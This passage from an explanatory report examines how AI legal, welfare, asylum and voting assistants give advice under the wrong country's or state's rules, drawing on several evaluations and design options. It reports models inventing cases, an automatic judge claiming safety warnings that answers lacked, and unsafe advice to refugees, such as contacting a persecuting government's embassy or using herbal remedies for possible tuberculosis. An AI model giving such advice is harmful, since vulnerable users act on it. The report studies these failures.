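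An officer in Andhra Pradesh would probably notice if the assistant gave an American emergency number. A member of the public might be less likely to notice an error, and might not be in the state. Telugu is also the main language of neighbouring Telangana, which has its own police force, so advice on where to report a crime could be for the right country but the wrong state. No test of the assistant has been published, so its error rate is unknown.

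Mina's search first picks the five most relevant Acts, using a short summary of each, and then looks for the best ten sections within them. Wasi and colleagues designed it this way because a simpler search had combined provisions from unrelated Acts. The embedding model handles Bengali and English, so the search doesn't need an English translation of the question.

On the multiple-choice paper of the 2022 exam for new lawyers, GPT-4o scored 18.6 per cent without documents, 62.4 per cent with a simple search and 69.2 per cent with a two-step search. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 30.2 to 75.6 per cent with the two-step search. Human candidates need 50 per cent to pass, and only about a quarter of them did that year. Giving the models the national statutes clearly helped a lot. But random guessing would score 25 per cent, so GPT-4o's 18.6 suggests that something besides ignorance lowered its marks,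 perhaps refusals or answers that the marking program could not read. The documents may therefore have helped somewhat less than the scores suggest.

An exam is also easier than a legal-aid desk because everyone knows which country's law it covers. For the written paper, Mina answered every question and then submitted the answers it rated best for marking. Candidates can choose their questions too, but a client needs an answer to the one she has. Law lecturers who gave Mina a mock oral exam complained that it did not ask clarifying questions. This loses a few marks in a bar exam, but in an advice service it could mean answering without ever finding out where the user works.

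Mina's corpus does not fully restrict answers to Bangladeshi law either, because the assistant can also search the open web. Wasi and colleagues print the prompt for filtering retrieved sections, which has a model judge whether each section is "directly relevant" to the user's query. An Indian page could easily pass that test. India and Bangladesh inherited the same Penal Code of 1860 from British rule, so an Indian page about it might happen to be right for Bangladesh. But India replaced its code in 2024, so newer Indian pages are a worse guide.

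Aftahee and colleagues used more realistic questions. They collected 250 questions from "Know Your Rights", a Bangladeshi Facebook group with over 200,000 members, where verified lawyers answer the public. In their prompt, they named Bangladesh and asked for a short answer in Bengali that cited Bangladeshi law. Many answers were good, but others contained invented cases, wrong procedures or potentially harmful advice. Three Bangladeshi lawyers rated OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini significantly better than the other models. The automatic judge's ratings did not show this difference.

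The lawyers marked whether each answer was correct for Bangladesh, so they would have counted an Indian rule as an error but not distinguished it from an invented one. *A Novel Evaluation Strategy for Domain-Specific Legal QA*, another study of Bangladeshi law, criticises the usual scores for ignoring whether an answer is valid in the jurisdiction. It proposes seven measures, including whether the statutes are valid and whether the law is current, but none specifically for foreign law.

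*Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) describes another Bangladeshi tool, an assistant small enough for a smartphone that searches 36,029 passages from the constitution and national legislation. Prothom Alo's *AI-based legal platform 'FindmyAdvocate' launched in Bangladesh* reports on a service that matches people with lawyers and offers preliminary guidance from an AI assistant around the clock. The newspaper mentions no test of that guidance. No legal-aid organisation appears to have published an evaluation in 2025 or 2026 that counts wrong-country answers from its own multilingual assistant.

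### How wrong-country advice can harm a legal case

A wrong deadline can end a claim that the user might have won. The Local explains that an Austrian employee generally has two weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, while the standard German period is three. A worker in Austria who relies on the German figure and files in the third week may be too late.

The rules on form make this worse. Austrian law generally allows an employer to dismiss someone orally, but German law generally requires written notice, and the three weeks start when the employee receives it. If an Austrian employer dismisses a worker by telephone and a chatbot tells her that a dismissal must be in writing, she could wait for a letter that never comes while her two weeks run out. If the chatbot also gives her the German three-week deadline, each rule would make the other seem more plausible.

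Advice can also send someone to the wrong place. The woman who lost her job while pregnant needed to contact ACAS and then an employment tribunal, and about one of her three months had already passed. Bing's suggestion of an attorney and a lawsuit could have used up more of that time, even if a lawyer had eventually redirected her. American lawyers see a milder version of this between states. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, imagines a client charged in Kansas who brings in a promising ruling from Tennessee. The lawyer then has to check whether Kansas courts follow the same rule, and the client may pay for the time. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

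The harm is hardest to detect when someone never claims a right she has. If our worker believes the American answer, she won't claim maternity pay, and she will have no reason to look for a form or check a deadline. Someone who is told she has more rights than she does will at least find out when her employer or a court disagrees.

Errors that don't involve foreign law can cause the same harms. When Ryan and Hardie asked about unpaid child maintenance, all four chatbots wrongly suggested that the user could enforce an informal agreement or obtain an order through the courts, when the correct route was the government's Child Maintenance Service. Mina's errors included miscounted time limits and confusion about which court should hear a case. In one answer, it said that Bangladesh's Penal Code has no general exceptions, although the code lists many, including self-defence. Removing every foreign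 document from a legal-aid service's corpus therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent these losses.

There appears to be no published case in which someone lost a claim because a chatbot used the wrong country's law. Advocaat.be, the Belgian bar's public advice site, warns in *Legal advice?* that recent court decisions show AI errors harming people's cases and adding to their costs, because the tools miss details of court rules or invent information. The lack of a documented wrong-country case is only slightly reassuring, since a person who misses a deadline or never claims a payment may not learn why, and a court would have no reason to record it.

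### Why a flawed assistant may still be worth using

Many people who would use a legal assistant have no lawyer to consult. Bangladesh has about 40,000 registered lawyers for more than 165 million people, or roughly one for every 4,100, according to Aftahee and colleagues. In India, according to ABA Journal, 80 per cent of people cannot get a lawyer by some measures, and the Supreme Court works in English, which most Indians do not speak. Even in Britain, a 2023 survey cited by Ryan and Hardie found that only 52 per cent of people with legal problems received professional help. Another 11 per cent had help from family, friends or others, and the rest had none.

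Cost is also a strong argument for Mina. Wasi and colleagues estimate that a long conversation with it would cost at most 10 US cents, about 12 taka, while basic legal advice in Bangladesh costs 2,000 to 10,000 taka. Their estimate covers computing but not the staff needed to update the laws and check the answers. Even if staffing raised the cost tenfold, a conversation would still be far cheaper than a consultation.

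The Facebook group is a free alternative, and its answers come from people who know Bangladeshi law. Aftahee and colleagues included only questions that a verified lawyer had answered, so their study does not show how many questions get no reply. Volunteers also can't promise an answer within two weeks, which is all the time an Austrian employee would have.

People would still use AI for legal questions if there were no public assistant. Davies cites a 2026 survey in which nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46 per cent said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. People who cannot get help from a local service may turn to a general chatbot, which has no local corpus and may assume the wrong country. An assistant that searches only Bangladeshi statutes would probably be safer for them, even with Mina's faults.

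This argument is weaker when the assistant would replace a good adviser or carry a government's name. People who would check a chatbot's answer with a friend may accept one from the labour ministry without checking. The argument is strongest for tools like Kommi's, which help a trained person who already knows which state's law applies. It would be sensible for a public service to start with questions where a mistake would do little harm, and to send anyone facing a court deadline straight to a human adviser.

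## What is known from welfare, refugee and voter information services?

Researchers have tested AI answers about food aid, asylum and voting, and aid organisations have piloted their own assistants. None appears to have published a count of answers that used the wrong place's rules, but some did record examples. The clearest cases of context mismatch come from the refugee projects.

### Food aid and Medicaid in seven American states

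A jurisdiction mismatch can happen inside one country. SNAP, the American food-aid programme, and Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, are federal programmes, but each state adds its own rules. In 2024, Michigan had extended Medicaid to more low-income adults under the Affordable Care Act and Texas had not, so the same adult could qualify in one state but not the other. Some states are now introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

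In the summer of 2024, a Georgetown University team began testing language models on both programmes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes the experiments, which covered seven states. The first experiment used questions that named the state, such as "I do not work, am I eligible for SNAP in Michigan?" The team put these questions to the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which could search the internet, and to GPT-4o through its developer interface, where it relied on its training alone.

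Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5 in three categories, one of which was whether an answer was both current and specific to the state. Average scores in this category ranged from 3.8, for questions about whether a particular income was low enough, to 4.5, for questions about households or other benefits. Answers that used another state's rules should have lost marks in this category, but so should answers that gave last year's limit for the right state, and the scores do not distinguish between these errors. The reviewers were not experts in the states' policies, so they may also have missed some out-of-state rules. The team published the questions, answers and scores, so someone could still count the answers that used another state's rules.

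Completeness scores were much worse, averaging only 2.0 for questions that asked for all the eligibility criteria at once. An answer that gave only the federal rules could have lost marks here too, because it would leave out any criteria the state had added.

In another experiment, the team gave GPT-4o a form that listed types of rule, such as income limits and citizenship requirements, and asked it to fill in the values for a particular state. Digital Government Hub's summary reports that, without documents, GPT-4o got every income and asset limit wrong in every state. It got every citizenship and work requirement right, and those rules are more likely to be the same across states. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned the shared rules but not the local ones. The results do not show where the wrong limits came from. GPT-4o may have used federal limits or another state's,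 but it may also have used old figures or made them up. Supplying the state's own documents largely solved the problem.

A model can pick the wrong rule even when it has the right state's documents. The team also had GPT-4o answer 228 questions from the states' policy manuals, with a separate file for each state. Average accuracy was above 4 out of 5 in every state. But when the team asked who could get SNAP in Georgia, one answer listed an age range of 53 to 59 and "Receiving SNAP assistance" among the conditions. The search had apparently found rules on work and training for people already in the programme. Filtering by state would not have prevented this, since every passage came from Georgia.

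The scanned pages of California's Medicaid document included revoked rules crossed out in pen, and a program that extracts the text could easily treat these rules as current.

### Can trained caseworkers spot a wrong answer?

An error does less harm if the reader notices it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP. The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions on California's version of the programme, based partly on government records of common mistakes, and had two experts confirm each answer. Each caseworker answered 45 questions.

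A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance to control how many were right. One caseworker's chatbot might be 53 per cent accurate and another's 100 per cent.

The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, and the caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70 per cent. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised the average to 57 per cent. But these averages combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones. The next table separates the two effects, giving the percentage of correct answers on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with an incorrect suggestion.

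| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0 | 85.4 | 29.7 |
| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9 | 79.1 | 22.2 |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4 | 67.7 | 13.2 |
| All 35 | 38.0 | 72.9 | 18.5 |

On the easy questions, caseworkers got three-quarters of answers right without help, but fewer than a third right when the chatbot was wrong. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions. Caseworkers also could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero.

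These people had four years' experience on average and knew they were answering for California. Someone applying for herself would usually know less about the rules. The study does not report whether any incorrect suggestion came from another state, but a rule from elsewhere would probably be no easier to spot than other errors unless the answer named the place. If our Sri Lankan worker has correctly heard from a colleague that maternity leave is 12 weeks, and the assistant tells her 26, she may well believe the assistant.

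The experiment may exaggerate this danger. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, nobody's food aid depended on the result, and about 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. In a real case, a caseworker could call the county office, and a worker could ask her union.

However, the suggestions were the best the researchers could select, and real chatbots have to answer open-ended questions. A chatbot from Nava, the company whose assistant inspired the study, correctly answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 76 per cent of the open-ended versions of 89 questions.

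Caseworkers with chatbots that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate scored 24 points higher than the control group. This is a good argument for giving caseworkers a reasonably accurate chatbot, but a weaker one for using an assistant that assumes one country's law by default, because its errors would affect some users more than others. In a service with mostly Indian users, an assistant that always assumed India could have a high average score and still be wrong for every Sri Lankan whenever the two countries' laws differed.

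### A prototype for asylum seekers in Turkey

To answer many questions about asylum in Turkey, an assistant needs the user's nationality as well as her location. Syrians can get temporary protection as a group, Europeans can apply for refugee status, and people from elsewhere can apply for what Turkish law calls conditional refugee status.

The Refugee Solidarity Network, an American non-profit, built a prototype chatbot for these users between October 2023 and January 2024. Cole explains in *Navigating Humanitarian AI* that the prototype searched more than 120 question-and-answer pairs from a website that the organisation runs with a Turkish partner. The builders collected the material for Syrians and non-Syrians separately so that the chatbot could fit its answers to the user's status.

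The corpus covered only Turkey, which kept out other countries' asylum law, but the chatbot could still give advice that didn't fit the user's situation. When a researcher asked what to do about a rejected asylum application, without mentioning detention, the chatbot explained how people in administrative detention can appeal. It gave a deadline of 15 days and the number of a hotline for detainees. Cole considered the answer factually correct but out of context, and thought a human expert would probably have left out the detention advice.

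This context mismatch may be more serious than Cole's description suggests. According to the chatbot's explanation, detained people usually go through an accelerated procedure, for which the main remedy is an appeal to a court. Someone who is not in detention may have another remedy or a different deadline, and could also be frightened by an answer that seems to assume she is about to be detained.

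Two of the three pages listed under the answer were about detention, so the search was probably the cause. Judging by their addresses, the two were the Syrian and non-Syrian versions of the same page. If so, the search returned material for both groups even though it had been collected separately.

The prototype handled another question better. When a researcher asked how long the asylum process takes, it said it had no specific information and recommended the Turkish partner organisation. It did this less often in Somali and Sorani Kurdish, the languages in which it performed worst overall. Its answers in these languages also contained more grammatical errors, which Cole thinks may reflect poor translations of the source pages. The team's evaluation was informal and produced no error rate.

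### Signpost's articles from many countries

Signpost, an information service for displaced people run by the aid organisation International Rescue Committee (IRC), is a bigger project with a corpus that covers many countries. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the IRC was testing chatbots for Signpost in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, in 11 languages. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a project page from the non-profit data.org, adds Mexico and Libya and gives the number of people served as 9,202. A later IRC account mentions pilots in eight countries.

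Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes how the chatbot handles one question. Abbas, a 29-year-old in Baghdad, writes on WhatsApp, "how do I get a passport in iraq". The program works out what kind of request this is and picks out the search words "get", "passport" and "iraq". It then searches a collection that includes almost 30,000 articles for similar passages, and sends the best ones to a language model with 166 standing rules. A second program checks the draft against 58 more rules and rewrites it if necessary. The reply lists its sources at the bottom.

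Without the word "iraq", the search could have returned articles about other countries' passports. The user found the WhatsApp number on the website of a particular information service, so the program could have inferred his country from the number he wrote to. The explainer does not describe such a step, though the current version of the program may have one.

One standing rule tells the model to say it does not know if none of the articles answers the question. That rule might not stop it from using a clear article about Kenyan passports.

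The IRC reports that its early pilots met quality standards about 75 per cent of the time and made staff nearly 70 per cent more productive, but that a person had to review the answers before they were safe to share. Some of the other 25 per cent presumably could have failed for their tone or for missing information, so the figure does not measure how often answers described the wrong country. A reviewer who works in the user's country should catch many foreign procedures, but the caseworker experiment is a reason not to rely on review completely, especially when a reviewer has many answers to check in a day.

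### Advice that is unsafe for refugees

The most serious context mismatches appear in an evaluation by Taraaz, a non-profit that studies AI and human rights, and Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) contains 655 evaluations based on 120 prompts about migration and asylum. Linguists compared answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish.

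Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that the models' answers often treated government offices as safe for the user. In one case, an answer in Farsi about a political refugee recommended contacting the Iranian embassy. An embassy is a normal place to ask about a lost passport or a birth certificate. But if someone has fled the Iranian government, contacting its embassy could reveal where she is and put her relatives at risk, even if the advice misstates no law.

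In another case, a user asked about enrolling an undocumented child in school, and the model recommended contacting the local authorities. Respond Crisis Translation writes that this would lead to detention and deportation, but the risk depends on the country and on which office the family contacts. American public schools, for example, must admit children regardless of their immigration status, and school districts are separate from the immigration police. An assistant that does not know the jurisdiction therefore cannot judge whether the advice is safe.

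In a third prompt, the user described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, and said they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. In every non-English evaluation, the answer listed herbal remedies. These symptoms can be signs of tuberculosis, among other illnesses, so a delay could be dangerous for the user and the people they live with. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list remedies and advised professional care. That answer is safer, but it still leaves the user without a way to get care. A useful answer would name a clinic that treats people without papers, and the assistant would need to know the user's city to find one.

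English answers were generally more accurate, specific and practical than those in the other four languages, with the largest gaps for Kurdish and Pashto. The evaluation's six categories include factual accuracy and safety, but not whether an answer assumed the wrong country or situation, so it gives no rate for either mismatch. Taraaz warns that some linguists did not fully check the laws and organisations named in the answers.

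An automatic judge would not have been a good substitute for the linguists. The team had Gemini rate the same answers, and it found differences in tone and empathy in 159 cases, compared with the linguists' 241. In several cases, it reported a safety warning that the answer did not contain. A service that relied on such a judge could easily overestimate how safe its advice was.

A follow-up project has tried to put the missing context into written instructions. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a blog post by the company Mozilla.ai, describes policies for programs that check a model's answers. One policy requires an answer to show awareness of hostile governments and the risk of detention. This should help with the embassy example, where the danger is fairly obvious once someone has thought of it. It will help less with the school example unless the checking program is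 also told which country the family is in.

### Arizona voters who asked in Spanish

The election tests began with a different problem, the quality of answers in Spanish. In autumn 2024, the news outlet Proof News, researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study and the fact-checking group Factchequeado wrote 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask. They put each question to five models in English and Spanish, which gave 250 answers. Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría report in *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* that 52 per cent of the Spanish answers and 43 per cent of the English ones contained inaccurate information.

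The article's summary box gives 50 and 40 per cent instead. Exactly 50 per cent is impossible with 125 answers in each language, so the box probably contains rounded or earlier figures. The gap is roughly ten points in both sets of figures.

One question was "What does it mean if I'm a federal only voter?" In Arizona, this is someone who has not provided proof of citizenship and may vote only in federal elections. When the team asked in Spanish, Llama 3 described the voting process in Mexico. Claude 3 Opus recommended contacting the election authorities in "your country or region" and gave Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Claude's answer is less harmful because it indicates that the country matters, but neither answer would help an Arizona voter.

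According to Dugdale and colleagues, models often answered Spanish questions with information about elections in Latin America or Spain, while their English answers were about the United States. This fits other researchers' measurements of how models assume a default jurisdiction based on the language of the question. But "often" does not give a rate, and the 52 per cent figure cannot be used as one, because the fact-checkers marked an answer as inaccurate if it contained any demonstrably false statement or even a broken link. They marked answers that failed to address the question as incomplete, so they might have put a true description of Mexican voting in that category instead.

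The investigators published their prompts and ratings. Because the ratings cover accuracy and completeness, someone would have to reread the answers to count those that were for the wrong country.

The English answers to the same question were also wrong. In Llama 3's answer, the term referred to voters in territories such as Puerto Rico and Guam, and in Claude's, it referred to people who had recently moved to a new state. Both answers were about the right country but did not give the term's meaning, which is specific to Arizona.

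All five models are now out of date. The test is still useful as an example of how a wrong-country answer looks to a voter, but its percentages are little evidence of how chatbots perform today.

### Voting answers in 2026

In June 2026, before the midterm elections, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni ran a larger test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which gave 1,800 answers (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the English answers, 71 per cent were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent of the Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 did best in both languages, with 89 per cent in English and 82 per cent in Spanish. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64 per cent in English and 40 per cent in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 61 and 38 per cent.

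Most of the difference between the languages came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. Outdated or plainly wrong answers made up 12 per cent of the total in English and 18 per cent in Spanish. These rates are much lower than the 2024 rates, but the newer test used different questions and stricter criteria for completeness, and the models could search the web.

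The researchers also set each query's location to the state in question. This is a sensible way to imitate a voter at home, but it gave the models the information that was missing in 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer a voter whose location it cannot detect. The researchers also had no category for answers that used another state's or country's rules.

Several answers suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. The models could have taken this from a state with looser rules or generalised too far.

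An outdated rule can also look like a wrong-state answer. In Arizona, a voter whose signature does not match has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it, but every model except Gemini gave the state's old limit of five business days in at least one language. For the election on 3 November, the deadline is the 8th, not the 10th, so a voter who relied on the old limit could be two days late.

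Spanish answers also sometimes confused polling places with county election offices, which the researchers attribute to overly literal translation. A voter could then go to the wrong building even if the chatbot had used the right state's law. Answers that cited no sources did especially badly. About a third were complete overall, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR on 2 November, the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could influence voters' decisions. Many people could be affected, since about half of American adults reported using chatbots in a Pew Research Center survey earlier that year, and about 42 per cent of those users said they searched for information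 with them.

Shortly before the election, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to official voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the connection in an update from 20 October. The connection works across languages in the United States and could prevent an answer like Llama's about Mexico, provided that ChatGPT recognises a question in Spanish as one about an American election.

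### Which of these systems translated the question?

None of these projects is known to have used a translate-retrieve-translate assistant. Most of the models received the question in the user's language and answered directly in that language.

| System or test | Languages | How it produced answers | What fixed the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown experiments | English | Directly, or from state manuals | The state named in the question |
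| Caseworker experiment | English | Prepared suggestions, no live chatbot | All questions were about California |
| Refugee prototype | Eight, including Arabic, Farsi and Somali | Search of questions and answers published in several languages | A corpus about Turkey |
| Signpost | 11 in the 2024 pilot | Search of Signpost's articles, with no translation step in the explainer | The country named in the question, in the published example |
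| Humanitarian evaluation | English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto, Sorani Kurdish | Directly | Not stated |
| Arizona test, 2024 | English and Spanish | Directly | Nothing, in questions that did not name Arizona |
| Ten-state test, 2026 | English and Spanish | Directly, with web search | A location set to the state |

Signpost is the least certain entry because the IRC has added languages such as Dari, Pashto and Hausa, which a builder might well support with machine translation.

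Translating the question into English first would probably have helped the Arizona voters. The English answers were about the United States, so Llama would have been less likely to describe voting in Mexico. But if Llama had repeated its English answer, a voter would have read in fluent Spanish that she lived in Puerto Rico or Guam. She might have found that easier to dismiss than a plausible rule from another mainland state.

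Translation might also have given the user with chest pain a better answer, since only the English version of Gemini ever refused to list herbal remedies. But the English warning would then have had to be translated accurately back into Pashto or Kurdish. Respond Crisis Translation's linguists found some of the Kurdish answers to be complete nonsense, so a builder should check the translated warning with a Kurdish speaker before relying on it.

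## How should an assistant establish whose rules apply?

An assistant must identify which jurisdiction governs the question, then keep other jurisdictions' rules out of the answer. It can identify the jurisdiction by asking the user or by using signals such as the user's phone number. It can exclude foreign rules by holding only one country's documents, or by labelling documents from many countries and filtering them. Most services need both steps, because even a perfect filter can't help our Sri Lankan worker until it is set to Sri Lanka.

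### Asking the user

The simplest method is to ask her, before answering, "Which country do you work in?" and offer buttons for the most likely replies. The program then adds "Sri Lanka" to the English question and to the search. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar program for legal questions, which looks for important facts missing from a question, asks about them with a set of options, and gives its analysis once it has them.

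People leave out facts that matter. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates each read about real civil cases for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The eight without legal training included 68.1 per cent of the details that experts considered essential, and the eight law students included 86.6 per cent. The group was small and the cases were all Chinese, so the experiment does not show how often people forget to mention their country. I expect people to omit it at least as often as other essential details, since few think of their own country's law as one of several.

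Asking users a question only helps if they reply. In one part of a health-advice study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. Some had not noticed them, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". Even so, more participants preferred this chatbot than preferred one that asked less. A public service should therefore ask its question first, on its own, and wait for the reply before answering.

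It also fails people who do not know which country's law covers them, and people who are afraid to say where they are.

### Guessing from language, phone number and network address

Language is the weakest of the usual signals of which country's rules apply. Wang and Suresh showed that models already infer a country from it. For Tamil, the most likely guess is India.

A phone number is better. An assistant on WhatsApp receives the number with the message, and the +94 prefix would separate our worker from a user in Chennai. But many migrants keep their old number so that their families can reach them. A Sri Lankan housekeeper who writes from a +94 number would get answers based on Sri Lankan labour law, even if she works in Kuwait.

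An IP address identifies an internet connection, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country. Looking up the address would place the housekeeper in Kuwait if she used her employer's wifi. The lookup can fail if she uses a roaming SIM or a virtual private network, which sends traffic through another country.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, tested language and network location separately. In August 2026 he asked the ChatGPT website, without logging in, to recommend accounting software for freelancers, varying the language of the question and the city of the connection. He ran each combination six times, and the table shows in how many of those runs each supplier appeared.

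| Connection | Language | Suppliers from the country of the connection | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt 6, Logo 6, Mikro 3 | None |
| Berlin | Turkish | Lexware 5, sevdesk 5, FastBill 4 | Turkish: Paraşüt 1, Logo 1, Mikro 1 |
| Istanbul | English | None | Global: FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Xero 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva 4, SimplBooks 4, Xolo 3 | At least one global supplier in all 6, no Russian ones |
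| Tallinn | English | None | At least one global supplier in all 6 |

The Turkish speaker in Berlin got an answer in Turkish that listed mostly German suppliers, which is what a migrant usually needs. So a system that knows the user's location can avoid inferring her country from her language.

The English results are more worrying for a translate-retrieve-translate assistant, because its model receives the question in English. Answers to English questions asked from Istanbul named no Turkish suppliers. Two of the six English answers from Tallinn mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian tax rules favoured a local product, but named only foreign ones. Żatuchin also points out that a call to the model through OpenAI's developer interface does not include the user's location. Most assistants reach their model through an interface of this kind, so the builder has to write the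 country into the request.

The study is thin evidence about law because it tested commercial recommendations, with only one question per product category and six runs per condition. If a quarter of English answers from Istanbul named a Turkish supplier, six runs would still include none of those answers about 18 per cent of the time (0.75⁶). The effect was absent for project-management software, where no answer in any language named a local supplier. Żatuchin suggests that language matters when national rules govern the product, as they do for accounting. That would make labour law a likely case too, but two product categories are too few to establish this. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of this kind.

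Signals are most useful for choosing what to ask. If the assistant asks "Is your job in Sri Lanka?", a user who works there can confirm with one tap, and the housekeeper in Kuwait can tap "No".

### A corpus with only one country's rules

Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had an assistant since January 2025. It searches only the portal's own pages, which cover more than 2,300 public services (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*), so it cannot retrieve an Indian or American statute.

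The answers seem fairly good. Branco and colleagues wrote 146 questions, each in a short and a chatty form, and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 5 for similarity to a correct one. The gov.pt assistant averaged 4.02 on the short questions and 4.01 on the chatty ones. The team's own system, which ran on local computers and searched the same portal, scored 4.14 and 3.97. Without the portal's documents, that system's model scored 3.53 and 3.55, so the national documents helped a good deal.

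The corpus doesn't establish whether Portuguese rules apply to the person asking. The assistant requires no login, so it has no account record of where that person lives. If a Portuguese cleaner who lives and works in Luxembourg asks how to claim child benefit, the search finds the portal's pages on Portuguese family benefits. The answer can be faithful to those pages and still be wrong for her. A single-country corpus causes this problem for emigrants and for people who live in the country but work outside it.

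A check for questions outside the service's scope may not catch her question, because child benefit is an ordinary subject for a government portal. The rival system compares each question with the titles of similar pages and declines if none fits. It correctly recognised 86 per cent of 42 out-of-scope questions, including a request for a cod recipe and a question about getting a refund for a tarot reading. The paper reports no questions about cross-border cases, and it does not describe how the official assistant decides what is in scope.

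### Labels and filters for many countries

Similarity scores don't account for jurisdiction, so a service that covers several countries can label each passage with the jurisdiction it applies to and exclude those that apply elsewhere before ranking the rest.

Ford and colleagues built a search system for AI laws that filters documents by jurisdiction. Each document is labelled with its jurisdiction, title, year, language and status, such as "enacted" or "draft", and every passage cut from it keeps those labels. To set the filter, the program looks for a jurisdiction's name in the question. If it finds none, a small language model tries to interpret forms such as "Chinese regulations". This worked for 49 of 50 test questions. The system retrieved nothing for the remaining question, which compared African Union and "Asian" approaches.

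Filtering after a wide first search, as this system does, can still fail when one country dominates the collection. If a collection held 1,000 passages on maternity leave and only ten were Sri Lankan, the top 100 results might include none of the ten, and the filter would leave nothing. It is safer to select the Sri Lankan passages first and search only those.

The system's comparison of Egypt and India was incomplete for a related reason. The system turns the filter off for comparisons, and its search did not retrieve the material it needed, although Ford and colleagues note that the corpus held two Indian documents. They suggest searching for each country separately, which would also suit a user whose case involves two countries.

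The label has to record where a rule applies, which may not be the publisher's country. A Sri Lankan government page for migrant workers might explain the labour law of Qatar. If the builder labels it "Sri Lanka" because a Sri Lankan ministry wrote it, the filter will give Qatari rules to someone asking about work on a Sri Lankan tea estate. Such mistakes do the most harm to users from countries with few documents, because there may be no other document to outrank the mislabelled one.

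### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant should ask about jurisdiction if

chance of a wrong assumption × harm of a wrong answer > burden of the question

All three must describe the same user, and the harm and the burden need a common unit. The table measures both in minutes of her time, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | "What does 'notice period' mean?" | "How much maternity leave do I get?" |
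| Chance that the assumed country is wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Harm if it is wrong | 2 minutes | 10,000 minutes, about four weeks' work |
| Expected harm | 0.4 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Burden of the question | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Decision | Answer at once | Ask first |

The assistant is four times as likely to be wrong about the low-stakes question, but asking still takes slightly more time than it saves. For maternity leave, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong assumption is greater than 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or one in 20,000. The calculation assumes that she replies and that her reply settles the matter. If only one user in ten replied, asking would still save an average of 50 minutes.

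The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates this value for each possible question. The model predicts the likely replies, estimates how well it could act after each one, and subtracts how well it could act now. It asks only if the gain exceeds a set penalty for asking. The tests included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Across tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did less well when the penalty was high. At 0.2 points per question, it scored −0.96 in one test, where asking nothing would have scored 0.

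The method depends on the model's own probability estimates, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. I would not trust a model to estimate the chance that it has the wrong country, because a model that assumes India by default may also give India a very high probability. The service's records are a better source. If 5 per cent of people who write in Tamil choose a country other than India when asked, the method should use 5 per cent as the chance that India is wrong.

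### The dispute over frequent questions

Lawyers tend to want assistants to ask more questions. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four American lawyers each reviewed ten chatbot conversations in their own field. Across immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, the lawyers complained that the chatbots did not ask for facts needed to give sound advice. One noted that people hurt in car accidents talk about broken bones, but that the chatbots never asked about neurological injuries. On this view, an assistant that answers without asking questions first is careless, even if it seems convenient.

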